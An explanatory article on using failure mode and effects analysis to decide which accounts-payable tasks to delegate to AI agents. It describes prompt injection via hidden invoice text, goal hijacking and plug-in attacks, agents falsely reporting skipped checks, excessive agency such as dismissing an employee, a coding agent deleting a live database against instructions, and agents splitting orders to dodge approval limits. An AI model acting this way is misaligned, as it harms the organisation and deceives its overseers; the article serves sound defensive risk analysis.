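# Using failure mode and effects analysis to decide which tasks to delegate to AI agents

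## What failure mode and effects analysis is, and what changes when the part is an AI agent

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out in advance how a product or procedure could fail. A team breaks the product or procedure into parts or steps and lists the ways each one could fail. For each failure, the team writes down the causes, the effects and whatever would prevent or catch it. The team then rates the failures to decide which to deal with first. Engineers developed the method for military equipment and spacecraft. Car makers, food producers and hospitals now use it too.

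The same kind of list can help an organisation decide whether to hand a task to an AI agent and how closely to supervise the work. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as email, code or payment systems. Much of the method carries over, but some of its assumptions do not, because engineers made them for parts such as valves and seals, which, unlike an agent, cannot be persuaded to misbehave.

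### Where the method came from

The earliest guideline was a US military procedure, MIL-P-1629, dated 9 November 1949 according to Lundteigen and Rausand's university lecture slides, *Extension to Chapter 3. FMECA*. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) points out that published histories disagree about the origin. Some say Ford created the method in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then. Others credit NASA. One of these is the Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide written under contract to a US Air Force laboratory. NASA was founded in 1958, so it cannot have created the method if the 1949 date is correct.

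NASA did take the method up early. Its contractors were using versions of it by the early 1960s, and the agency issued its own procedure for the Apollo programme in 1966. Ford brought FMEA into the car industry in the 1970s, after the scandal over fuel-tank fires in its Pinto, and applied it to manufacturing processes as well as to the cars themselves. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors later agreed on a single manual for their suppliers, which first came out in 1993. The fourth edition, AIAG's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2008), covers both uses. (AIAG is the Automotive Industry Action Group, a trade body. The extra C in some titles stands for criticality, a ranking of failures by severity and likelihood together, but engineers often use FMEA and FMECA as synonyms.)

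A design FMEA covers a product and its parts, while a process FMEA covers the steps by which people make, maintain or operate something. For an aircraft's brakes, the design analysis would cover a rubber seal that hardens with age, and the process analysis would cover a fitter who scratches the seal while installing it. The earliest FMEAs look more like today's design FMEAs, according to Barsalou, while process FMEAs now get most of the emphasis.

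Delegating work to an agent is closer to the subject of a process analysis, since the agent takes over steps that a person used to perform. Lindsey (2024), in *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment*, a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, recommends a process analysis of individual tasks when a planned action could do harm. The failures to look for include plain errors, steps left incomplete or overdone, and steps taken at the wrong time or not at all, which apply about as well to accounting as to satellite work.

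### One row of a worksheet

The team records its results in a worksheet, with one row for each failure mode. A failure mode is a specific way a part or step can fail to do what it should. The row below, turned on its side to fit the page, is for a rubber sealing ring in an aircraft's brakes. The ratings are illustrative.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Sealing ring in the brake manifold, channel A |
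| Function | Keep hydraulic fluid in channel A |
| Failure mode | Fluid leaks from channel A into channel B |
| Causes | Ring stays squashed after long compression; damage to its surface during assembly |
| Phase | Landing |
| Local effect | Lower pressure in the main brake hose |
| Effect one level up | No braking on the left wheel |
| End effect | Aircraft slows poorly and drifts sideways, with a risk of collision |
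| Means of detection | Flight computer shows low pressure in the left main brake; the self-test runs every minute |
| Severity (S) | 10 |
| Likelihood (O) | 4 |
| Detection (D) | 2 |
| Risk priority number | 80 |
| Action | Add an independent hydraulic channel or a second seal |

The analysis defines a part's function before its failures, because something counts as a failure only if it breaks a requirement. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a pump that must deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute. Its failure modes include no flow, too little flow, too much flow and fluctuating flow, and in the last three the pump is still running. An agent's failures are often like those three, as when it finishes its task but the document it produces is wrong.

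The team works backwards from the failure mode to its causes and forwards to its effects. It traces the effects through several levels, because a drop of pressure in a hose matters only for what it does to the wheel and then to the aircraft. People new to the worksheet tend to mix up the columns, partly because the correct column for a problem depends on which part the row covers. A leak is the failure mode in a row about the seal, but it is a cause in a row about the whole left brake, where the failure mode is the loss of braking.

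The severity rating (S) ranks how bad the effect is, usually from 1 to 10. The team rates the worst realistic effect on the whole system. On the safety scale that Lundteigen and Rausand reproduce, a 10 means death or major injury. The likelihood rating (O, for "occurrence", the name in FMEA manuals) ranks how often the failure or its cause arises. The detection rating (D) ranks how hard the failure is to catch before it does harm, so a higher number means worse detection. A 1 or 2 means that existing checks will almost certainly find the problem, and a 10 means that they almost certainly will not. The seal gets a 2 because of the warning in the cockpit. A team that doubted whether a crew on the runway could act on the warning would choose a higher number.

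Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number, or RPN:

RPN = S × O × D = 10 × 4 × 2 = 80

The maximum RPN is 1,000. After proposing an action, the team rates the row again as though the action were in place. Suppose the engineers add an independent hydraulic channel. The seal leaks as often as before and the same warning comes on, but the left wheel keeps braking, so severity might fall to 4 and the RPN to 32. Only severity changes because, under one of Lindsey's rules, a backup alters the consequence of a failure but not its likelihood or detection. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a redesign lowers severity from 7 to 5 and detection from 5 to 4 while likelihood stays at 8, which cuts the RPN by 43 percent, from 280 to 160.

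An RPN means little outside the analysis it came from. Lindsey uses scales of 1 to 5, so the highest possible product is 125 and an 80 would be alarming. Even if two companies both rate from 1 to 10, they may define the ranks differently, which makes their numbers very hard to share. Multiplying ranks is also questionable, and the car industry's 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with a table of priorities.

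### The ground rules, and the ones an agent breaks

Before filling in rows, the team writes down its assumptions. NASA's *Standard for Performing a Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, an undated draft, includes two that appear in most versions of the method: failures happen one at a time, and all inputs to the item are within specification. An engineer analysing a spacecraft's radio, for instance, assumes that the signals from the Earth station always stay within their limits. Lindsey adds the assumptions that every item is as good as new, that it can do its job unless it has failed, and that nobody sabotages or misuses the system.

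These rules keep the work manageable. A system with 50 failure modes needs 50 rows, but it has 1,225 possible pairs of failures, and few teams would analyze them all. The rules are also reasonable for a spacecraft, because its engineers can write a specification for the station's signals and test the radio against it.

The assumption about inputs fails as soon as an agent reads text from outside the organisation, because nobody can write a specification for the next email from a stranger. Screening for malformed input, which might protect a radio, doesn't help much here, since a harmful instruction can be a well-formed sentence. In an attack called prompt injection, someone places text in material that an agent will read so that the agent follows an outsider's instructions. A supplier's invoice might contain a line, invisible to a person looking at the page, that directs the agent to pay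 a different account. An analyst who kept the usual exclusion of sabotage would never list this failure, so that exclusion must also be dropped. The analyst then has the awkward task of rating the likelihood of something that an attacker does on purpose.

The rule of analyzing one failure at a time holds up better, though it has always had an exception. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) requires the analyst to treat each failure as the only one in the system unless nobody could detect it. For an undetectable failure, the analyst also looks for a second failure that could combine with it to produce a critical or catastrophic result.

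AI agents often make it necessary to analyse failures together because they can engage in deception, which here means giving a false account of their work, reasons or abilities in a way that serves some goal or reward. For example, an agent might skip a required check and then report having done it, and the reviewer may see only the report. Listing the omission and the false report in separate rows, each assuming the other didn't happen, would make both look less serious than they are. Deception also complicates the detection rating, because the failure partly consists of false evidence.

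A less obvious problem is the assumption that an item can do its job unless it has failed. A brake seal has been tested for the pressures it will face, but an agent given a new task may never have been able to do it, in which case a wrong result doesn't mean anything has broken. The analysis therefore also has to establish whether the agent is capable of the task.

The Department of Defense excluded software from its 1980 FMEA standard. Later users were less strict, and Lindsey's handbook covers both hardware and software. A more serious doubt concerns failures that arise from unforeseen interactions between components. Shefa and Topcu (2025) compared three safety methods in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* and judged FMEA ill-suited to such failures. They reviewed the literature and did not test the methods side by side, but their conclusion follows fairly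 directly from how the worksheet works. A team that goes through a system row by row will tend to miss failures that belong to no single row. An agent with access to a mailbox, a calendar and a payment system has many opportunities to cause failures of this kind.

### From ranking repairs to deciding who does the task

Delegation means handing all or part of a task to an agent. The delegation level is how much of the task the agent does without a person, from only drafting to acting alone.

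Choosing that level is a different use of FMEA from the ordinary one. Engineers mostly use the method on a design that already exists, at least on paper, to decide which weaknesses to fix first. Lindsey gives this as the purpose of the RPN, and NASA's draft gives the same purpose. Classical FMEA has other uses too. The Department of Defense wanted interim reports that compared alternative designs, and Lundteigen and Rausand list deciding whether the system is acceptable as the first aim of a review. But nobody reviewing the seal in the table is deciding whether the aircraft should have brakes. With an agent, not using one is a real option and usually the current arrangement, because a person already does the task.

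So the person needs a worksheet too. Clerks mistype account numbers and approve invoices late on a Friday without reading them, so an error rate that looks alarming for an agent may be no worse than theirs. Lundteigen and Rausand list the ease of forgetting human error among the method's drawbacks, and forgetting it here would bias the decision against the agent. A fair comparison also has to include the clerk's informal checks, because leaving them out would bias the decision towards the agent. An experienced clerk may notice that an invoice looks odd and ring the supplier, a check that isn't in any written procedure and is lost when the clerk stops seeing the invoices.

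Relative ratings are enough to choose which repair to make first, but not to decide whether to delegate a task. A ranked list always has something at the top, whether the risks on it are trivial or intolerable. The Reliability Analysis Center cautioned that criticality numbers, being subjective, should serve only as indicators of relative severity. The decision to delegate depends on how much harm would get through in total, compared with how much gets through now. Twenty minor failures, none of which would reach the top of a repair list, could together be a good reason to leave the task with a person.

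The last column of the worksheet also changes, because an organisation that rents its AI model from a developer usually cannot retrain it the way aircraft engineers can redesign a seal. It has to change which tools the agent can use, whose approval the agent needs before it sends or pays anything, and which steps stay with a person. Most of these changes are choices of delegation level, and they affect the ratings. If the agent only drafts payments, someone can catch a wrong account number before the money is sent, but an agent that pays on its own sends the money without that check. The failure mode is the same in both cases, but its detection rating differs, and its severity rating may too. A team therefore has to rate a task separately at each delegation level it is seriously considering.

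There is some precedent for this in J1739, the FMEA standard from the engineering society SAE, which lists three occasions for an analysis: something new, a change to something old, and the use of an existing design or process. Delegation mostly belongs with the third, because the agent is already on the market but the job is new.

Timing is less of a problem than in engineering, though. Shefa and Topcu cite estimates that the cost multiple for correcting a fault rises from about six in conceptual design to a hundred in development and a thousand in production or testing, so engineers try to finish the analysis early. Moving an agent from acting alone back to drafting may only require a change of permissions. An organisation can start with a low level of autonomy, watch what happens and raise it later, provided it could tolerate one occurrence of any failure it is waiting to see.

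## Dividing the work and listing how an agent could fail

A team analysing a brake can start from its parts list, but a team analysing office work has to write its own list of tasks, and how it divides the work affects every rating that follows. For example, an agent handling accounts payable (paying a company's suppliers) might be good at comparing invoices with orders but dangerous with access to suppliers' bank details, and a single rating for the whole job would hide that difference.

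### Splitting the job into tasks

The job in this example has five parts: matching invoices to orders, answering suppliers, changing the bank details on file, releasing payments, and reporting at the end of the month. In an online guide to FMEA for software, NASA recommends breaking a system into "bite-size chunks" and then using experience to decide which of those need breaking down further.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives a more definite rule, called contract-first decomposition. The delegator must be able to verify a task's result precisely, and splits the task further if the result is too subjective, costly or complicated to verify. For example, answering suppliers is too broad a task because nobody can check a month of correspondence in one go. Drafting a single reply is narrow enough, since a clerk can compare the draft with the ledger before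 it goes out.

Splitting a task further doesn't always make it easier to check. A month-end report, for example, includes estimates of what the company owes for goods that arrived without an invoice, and dividing an estimate into smaller estimates makes it no easier to check. Tomašev and colleagues allow for giving some pieces to people, and these estimates are good candidates. Each split also creates a handoff where information can get lost, and according to NASA's guide, some researchers find more problems at interfaces than anywhere else in software development. For short, routine tasks with little at stake, specifying and checking each piece may take more effort than the work is worth.

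One workable rule is to stop dividing when everything in a task needs the same permissions and could sensibly have the same delegation level. Drafting an email and sending it are separate tasks because they need different permissions, but reading the date and total on an invoice is a single task. Under this rule, the five parts become nine tasks.

| Task | Function | Inputs | Tools and permissions |
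|---|---|---|---|
| Match invoices | Pair each invoice with its order and delivery record; flag any difference | Invoices, orders, delivery records | Read all three; record a match or a flag |
| Draft replies | Answer a supplier's question from the ledger | Supplier's email, ledger | Read mailbox and ledger; save drafts |
| Send replies | Send the approved text to the right supplier | Approved draft, address on file | Send email |
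| Confirm a change of bank details | Establish that the request came from the supplier | Request, phone number already on file | Read supplier file; telephone |
| Enter new bank details | Record the confirmed account and change nothing else | Confirmed request | Edit supplier file |
| Prepare the payment run | List approved invoices that are due, with amounts and accounts | Matched invoices, approvals, due dates, supplier file | Read these; create a list |
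| Release the payment run | Instruct the bank to pay the approved list, once | Approved list | Bank access |
| Compile month-end totals | Add up what the company has paid and still owes | Ledger | Read ledger; write report |
| Estimate unbilled costs | Estimate what the company owes for goods without invoices | Delivery records, past invoices | Read these; write report |

Each function should be specific enough for someone to tell when the agent has failed to perform it. "Handle bank details" would permit almost anything. If the function includes "change nothing else", then tidying up the supplier's address at the same time counts as a failure. The permissions column should record what the agent is able to do, regardless of its instructions. If the tool that saves drafts can also send them, listing drafting and sending as separate tasks doesn't prevent an agent assigned only to drafting from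 sending. The worksheet for the clerk who does the job now should use the same nine tasks so that the two worksheets can be compared.

Each task also needs an operating envelope, meaning the inputs, tools, permissions and model version for which its ratings are meant to hold. For matching, the envelope might be typed English invoices under $10,000 that have an order number and come from suppliers already on file, handled by one named model version with the permissions in the table. A handwritten invoice falls outside the envelope and goes to a clerk. If the only safeguard is an instruction telling the agent to send it there, "processes an invoice outside the envelope" belongs on the list of failures.

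The team can also use the envelope to judge when its evidence is out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, an envelope and documented evidence. They recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, because results from the old configuration may no longer apply. A company that rents its model may not control when the model changes, which is a good reason to record the version number on the worksheet.

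### What to note about each task

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics for describing tasks. They had in mind large markets where agents bid for work and hand parts of it to other agents, but the list is just as useful to a company with one agent. Criticality, verifiability and reversibility matter most for this analysis because they directly affect severity and detection.

Criticality is how important a task is and how bad the consequences of failure could be. It resembles the severity rating, but it applies to a whole task rather than a single failure. For example, releasing payments is a critical task, but one of its possible failures, paying a supplier a day late, is usually minor. Criticality is most useful for deciding which tasks to examine most closely. A team might reasonably list fifteen failures for entering bank details and three for adding up the month's totals.

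Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to check the result. Anyone with the ledger can recompute the month-end totals in seconds. A request to change bank details is harder to check because nothing in the email can prove who sent it, so someone has to ring the supplier on a number the company already had. Verifiability is the main input to the detection rating, but people don't always check results that they could check, so the team should record both whether a result can be checked and whether someone does check it.

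Reversibility is how far anyone can undo a task's effects. Tomašev and colleagues count sending an external email, executing a trade and deleting a database as irreversible, and drafting an email as reversible. Reversibility affects severity, because a mistake that someone corrects the next morning usually does little harm. It also affects detection, because a check after an irreversible step is too late. A natural place to divide a task is therefore just before such a step, as in the table, where preparing the payment run is separate from releasing it.

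Some errors are reversible only for a while. A wrong account number in the supplier file is easy to correct before the next payment run, but after that the company has to ask whoever received the money to return it. So it helps to note how long the team has to reverse an error, as well as whether it can be reversed.

The other eight characteristics need less attention. Complexity, uncertainty and duration give early hints about likelihood, since a long task with ambiguous inputs has more chances to go wrong. Resource requirements and constraints mostly repeat the permissions and the envelope. Contextuality, meaning how much background and sensitive information the task needs, shows what the agent could leak. Cost helps to decide whether delegation is worthwhile. Subjectivity can stop the analysis, because if success is a matter of taste, the team can't say what would count as failure. Accounts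 payable involves little subjectivity, apart from the tone of emails.

### Filling in the failure column

The quickest way to begin is to ask, for each function, how the agent might fail to do it, do it wrongly, do too much of it, or do it when nobody asked. Timing should also have its own row, because much of the protection in accounts payable depends on doing steps in order.

| Prompt | Enter new bank details | Release the payment run |
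|---|---|---|
| Not done | Old account stays on file; payment goes to a closed account | Suppliers go unpaid |
| Done wrongly | One digit of the account number is wrong | Bank receives the wrong list |
| Done too much | Agent updates every branch of a supplier when one has moved | Bank pays the same list twice |
| Done when not asked | Agent copies a new account number from the foot of an invoice | Agent releases a list that nobody approved |
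| Wrong time or order | Agent enters the account before anyone has rung the supplier | Payment leaves before the goods arrive |

The prompt about doing things nobody asked for matters more for an agent than for a seal, which has few ways to do more than its job. NASA's guide distinguishes "must work" functions from "must not work" functions, and an agent with several tools needs a long list of "must not work" functions. The team finds them by going through the permissions column and asking, for each action the agent can take, what would happen if it took that action at the wrong moment.

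The guide's category for unexpected but correct actions is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent notices a mistyped account number and, without authority, replaces it with the right one. No money is lost, but the agent was able to change bank details without a phone call, so the event belongs in the worksheet.

Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when an agent recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. Asking for help counts as a failure to do the task only if the agent hands back so many invoices that the clerk gains nothing by delegating the job.

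One of the guide's sample ground rules excludes failures caused by human error, and an analysis of agents should not adopt it. An agent's main safeguard is often a person who approves its work, so the table needs a row for a reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading.

### Using published lists

Questions about a task's function help a team identify what could go wrong, but are less help in identifying why. A team that had never heard of prompt injection would still write "pays the wrong account", but would list only typing errors and misread scans in the causes column. Published lists of failures help a team find causes it would otherwise miss.

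Microsoft's list of agent failures is the closest to this method because it came from an FMEA. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published in April 2025 by Bryan, Severi and colleagues on the company's AI Red Team, analyzes existing agent systems and designs they expected to see. The team attacks Microsoft's own products to find weaknesses. Microsoft says the team began with failures from its own tests, then refined the list with other groups in the company and interviewed outside developers.

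The result was a two-by-two table of 27 failure modes. One axis separates security failures, where the system loses confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society. The other separates failures unique to agents from those that also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents. The latter include "excessive agency". In Bryan and colleagues' example, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has full access to the personnel system, dismisses the employee.

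A team that only went through the nine tasks would probably miss another failure mode, which the taxonomy calls organisational knowledge loss. For example, an organisation hands its financial records to an agent, the company providing the agent goes out of business, and nobody left at the organisation knows how to produce the accounts. This can happen even if every task had gone well until then, so the failure mode needs a row for the job as a whole.

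In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven more modes after a year of testing deployed agents. The last column below applies them to accounts payable.

| Mode added in 2026 | Meaning | Possible form in accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside component carries instructions that change the agent's behaviour | The description of an invoice-reading plug-in tells the agent to skip checks for one supplier |
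| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal | An invoice arrives with a "revised payment procedure" |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and another agent accepts the claim | The mailbox agent claims authority to approve payments |
| Computer-use visual attack | Something on a screen or in an image carries instructions that people don't notice | A scanned invoice contains text too small to read |
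| Session context contamination | Material planted early in a session biases later steps | An early message mentions a change of bank, so a later forged request looks expected |
| Plug-in abuse | A malicious tool exploits trust built into the protocol that connects agents to tools | A currency converter overrides the instructions of the payment tool |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | The agent tells a caller which payments need a person's approval |

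Microsoft advises asking of each mode whether it can occur in the system, under what conditions, and whether any control would prevent or detect it. Often a mode can't occur. Users are unlikely to become emotionally attached to an accounts-payable agent, so the team can strike out "parasocial relationships". A company with a single agent can also strike out trust between agents, but it should write down the reason, because that mode becomes relevant if it adds a second agent. The original list came with a warning that it was not exhaustive, and seven modes had to be added in just over a year.

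Many of these entries are causes rather than failure modes as the worksheet defines them. For example, prompt injection and a misread scan can both cause an agent to pay the wrong account. They should still have separate rows because they need different controls and the likelihood of prompt injection depends on an attacker.

Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels by where they arise. The first is technical components, as when the agent misreads an amount. The second is the operational loop, as when the bank's system times out and the agent retries without checking whether the payment went through, so the supplier gets paid twice. The third is conduct, where the agent does something it had no authority to do, such as entering an account that nobody confirmed. The fourth is networks of agents and their governance, for example when a checking agent approves the mistakes of the agent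 it checks. A serious incident may involve all four. The levels are useful because they call for different remedies. Better validation, for instance, does little about excessive permissions. For conduct, Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while trusting the agent no more than an unvetted computer account.

They also provide a ready-made table, called AI-FMEA, that lists twelve failure modes with typical causes, warning signals and controls for each. For unsafe actions, the causes include excess permissions and mistaken targets, the signals include attempts to access passwords or delete things, and the controls include confirmation by a person and a way to roll the action back. The table has no numerical ratings for severity, likelihood or detection, and no column for effects, which a team would need to rate severity. This is sensible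 for a general table, because the effect of an unsafe action depends on what the agent has access to. A team can copy the causes and controls but has to work out the effects itself.

Lists written by researchers may also lean towards the failures that interest researchers. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, compared 397 failure records from academic papers with 1,196 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The papers emphasised failures in planning, reasoning and knowledge, while the GitHub reports concentrated on problems with tools, connections to other software and carrying out actions. Part of the gap may arise because a broken connection produces an error message, while a poor plan may produce nothing that anyone would file as a bug. Both sets of records date from 2025 or earlier, so the proportions may well have changed. Still, an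 accounts-payable team should ask its IT department what breaks as well as reading published lists of failures.

The same symptom can need different fixes depending on the cause. Li and colleagues contrast an agent that keeps repeating a failed request while ignoring the error message with an agent that sends a correct request to a service that has changed. Someone watching would see a failed request in both cases, but a limit on retries would help with the first, and monitoring the outside service would help with the second.

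### Agents that fail together

A common response to an unreliable agent is to have another agent check its work. This looks very effective in a worksheet that considers failures one at a time. If the matching agent gets one invoice in ten wrong and the checker misses one error in ten, only one invoice in a hundred should still be wrong after the check. This calculation assumes that the checker's misses are unrelated to the matching agent's mistakes.

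*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested that assumption on retail and financial tasks such as order arithmetic, refund rules and transaction limits. One agent handed its work to another, and a program scored whether each had met its requirements. When both agents were copies of the same model, the first failed on 39.4 percent of 6,000 tasks and the second on 37.2 percent. If the failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6 percent of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3 percent. The paper's counts imply that the second agent failed on 92 percent of the tasks that the first failed on.

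The second agent may have repeated some of the first one's errors because it received the first one's output. But failures still overlapped when copies worked on the same task without seeing each other's answers. In a layout with three workers, when at least one member of a same-model pair failed a task, both failed it about 83 percent of the time.

Replacing the second agent with another company's model reduced the overlap in the handoff only from 90 percent to 79 percent. The models were fairly small and failed on more than a third of the tasks, and the agents were doing linked work rather than checking each other's work, so these percentages won't apply to a good checking agent. In a smaller run with the much stronger Grok 4.5 as the first agent, failures were rare and the overlap was 29 percent, but the second agent still failed on all 33 tasks where Grok did.

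Models share errors partly because some cases are hard for all of them, not only because agents run on the same model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested language models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which they had to work out what a teammate was thinking. Each model's accuracy and the differences in how hard teammates were to read were enough to predict shared errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 67 different models all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or about 5 percent. Seventeen is a small sample, but if errors were independent, the number would be close to zero. A similar case in accounts payable would be a badly scanned invoice that every model misreads.

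The worksheet needs rows for joint failures, such as "matching agent and checking agent both accept the wrong total". To find them, the team can list what each control shares with the agent it checks, such as the model, instructions, memory or source document. A short program that compares the account number on a payment with the one on file shares very little with the agent. A manager who reads only the agent's summary of an invoice depends on the agent more than it seems, because an error in the summary misleads the manager too.

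Agents can also cause trouble together when none of them has broken down. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which examined 385 faults from 40 software projects, found that failures rarely stay within one component. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe six ways in which a group of agents inside one organisation can fail:

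- **Cascading reliability failures:** one agent reads 10.5K on a chart as 105K, and others order materials, schedule overtime and book trucks to match.
- **Communication failures:** an engineering agent reports that a substation is "stable", and a publicity agent announces that the power is back.
- **Monoculture collapse:** five fraud-detection agents that use the same model all miss the same new scheme, and their agreement looks like confirmation.
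- **Conformity bias:** agents fall in with a confident colleague, so the group ends up surer than any of its members was.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** one agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another, seeing the same forecast, raises the price and kills the demand.
- **Mixed motives:** agents with different targets work against each other.

These examples are invented, so they show what to look for but not how often it happens. In the mixed-motives example, an inventory agent tries to keep shelves full while a cash-flow agent tries to reduce the money tied up in stock. The cash-flow agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders over $10,000. The inventory agent then splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts. A row about either agent alone would miss this failure, because splitting an order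 is harmless until there is a limit to avoid.

To catch such cases, the team can add a row for each handoff between agents, each approval limit, and each pool of money or information that two agents share. This takes far fewer rows than listing every possible pair of failures. These failures also need different remedies. Having agents record their judgments before they see each other's can reduce conformity, but it doesn't remove a blind spot they all started with.

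### Asking a language model for more failures

A team can still miss failures through habit, no matter how many lists it uses. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, tested whether language models could find failures that experts had overlooked in the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that outlines organs on scans and plans radiotherapy. The test was demanding because one of the earlier expert analyses of the software had already found 290 possible failures.

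Physicists, software developers and quality engineers who knew the system each questioned a language model in their own way. This produced 190 failure modes. The team threw out 44 as vague or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 that weren't in the earlier analyses. The experts rated most of these as minor. Three had a risk priority number above 125, the threshold from an earlier study, and all three concerned people: staff skip the manual checks because they assume the software has done them, each person assumes a colleague is responsible, or nobody has the job of validating the outlines. Two groups of users in South Africa found the risks plausible but said their own procedures already guarded against them.

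It is hard to tell how much the models contributed. Experienced people steered them, and the study did not test what a similar team would find in a fresh session without them. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the highest-rated discovery resembles an item in an earlier analysis, although they distinguish the two by cause. Still, the exercise produced 79 additional rows for a system that experts had already studied closely.

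The models were much less useful for rating the failures. On average they gave the 79 failures a risk priority number of 110, while the experts gave them 36. Their ranking of the failures also matched the experts' ranking little better than chance, scoring 0.53 on a measure of agreement where chance would produce 0.5. Models newer than those in this study, which included ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, may do better, but for now it makes sense to let a model suggest rows and have people rate them.

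An accounts-payable team could give a model the task table and the envelopes and ask about one task at a time. This should preferably not be the model that will do the work, because that model may miss some of its own weaknesses. The team should also ask its own staff about the three findings about people. For example, a manager might release a payment run assuming that a clerk had called the supplier about its new account, while the clerk assumed that the agent had dealt with it.

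## Rating severity and likelihood

A team can work out most severity ratings from what the agent has access to. Likelihood is harder to reason about because nobody has years of experience with a new agent, so likelihood ratings should come from counting failures in trials and logs.

### The worst credible effect

If nothing catches an agent's failure, the harm depends mostly on the agent's permissions and how many records or people one mistake can affect. It also depends on how quickly someone can undo the damage.

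A more powerful tool can make an agent's mistakes more severe even if the agent is no more careless. In the row for a wrong digit in a supplier's account number, suppose the agent can edit only one supplier at a time and the company owes that supplier $4,000. The worst credible loss is then about $4,000 and some goodwill. If the agent can also import a spreadsheet of changes, a similar slip, such as shifting a column down by one row, could give all 600 suppliers the wrong account. The next payment run might then send $900,000 to the wrong places.

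Limits that software enforces should lower a severity rating because they reduce the damage a failure can do. For example, a bank that rejects any payment over $10,000 limits how much an agent can lose in a single mistaken payment. Instructions should not lower the severity rating, because they may make a failure less likely but don't reduce the damage when the agent ignores them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) mentions a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

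"Credible" leaves room for judgement. Suppose an agent can pay up to $10,000 per invoice and handles 100 invoices a day, and someone checks the payments each morning. In theory, it could lose $1 million before anyone noticed. An accident, such as paying every invoice twice, would more plausibly cost 100 times the average invoice, or $120,000 if the average is $1,200. An attacker would raise every payment to the $10,000 limit, so the row for an attack may need a higher severity rating than the row for an accident, even though the agent does the same thing in both.

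The time to undo an error should include the time before anyone learns of it. A regular supplier who gets paid twice will probably notice and credit the next invoice, so the company loses the use of its money for a month. If the money went to the wrong account, the company may not find out until the unpaid supplier complains 30 days later, when the account could be empty. Restoring last night's copy of the supplier file might take an hour, but it doesn't bring back payments the agent has already made from the faulty file. The team also shouldn't rely on that copy if nobody has ever tried to restore it.

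### Four severity classes

People using a ten-point scale can argue at length about whether a late payment is a 4 or a 5, so it helps to start with fewer classes. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, has four, defined by deaths, injuries, environmental damage and money lost. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) redefines them for agents that do audit work. The table gives their meanings with examples from accounts payable, and the last column shows one reasonable way to fit the classes to a ten-point scale.

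| Class | Meaning for an agent's work | Example | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The whole process can no longer be relied on; automated work must stop | Agent overwrites every supplier's bank details and releases the payment run | 9–10 |
| Critical | Results are materially wrong, or something important is missing | Agent leaves a $200,000 delivery out of the month-end accounts | 7–8 |
| Marginal | Results are worse than they should be but still usable | Agent pays a supplier a week late | 4–6 |
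| Negligible | Almost no effect on operations | Agent saves a reply in the wrong folder | 1–3 |

The team should attach its own sums of money to these classes, since a $200,000 loss could be minor for one company and bankrupt another. It also has to decide which agents the scale will cover. If the organisation will use the same scale to rate an agent that handles prescriptions, it may want to reserve 10 for deaths, in which case no failure in accounts payable would be rated 10.

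Boston and colleagues use the severity classes to decide which findings people review. People examine every catastrophic or critical finding but only a sample of the marginal ones. In 220 runs on invented audit documents, their monitors produced 10,210 marginal findings and 243 critical ones, so people had to examine about one finding in 43. The company was testing its own method on a system with known defects, and the ratio will differ elsewhere. The reduction in review also depends on the class definitions being right. Fixed rules sorted the findings, so if they wrongly label a type of failure as marginal, they will do so every time.

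### Why an average hides the worst failures

It is tempting to summarise an agent's failures in a single figure. Pan and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues both give a standard formula for doing so:

risk ≈ P(violation) × expected severity given a violation

A violation here means that the agent breaks one of its requirements, for example by paying the wrong amount. The formula multiplies how often violations happen by the average harm per violation. It is useful because it separates frequency from harm, but very different agents can have the same product.

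An agent that makes a $20 mistake on a tenth of its tasks loses an average of $2 per task, and so does an agent that makes a $20,000 mistake on one task in 10,000. A trial of 300 tasks would reveal about 30 of the first agent's mistakes, and the company could decide whether to accept them. The second agent would have a 97 percent chance of completing the same trial without a mistake. If the company then gave it 2,000 tasks a month, it would make a mistake costing $20,000 about once every five months.

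Pan and colleagues expect agents to look more like a mixture of the two, with mostly harmless failures and a few disastrous ones, which statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution. The average harm in a trial then depends largely on whether a disaster occurs during it. Usually none does, so the average is too low.

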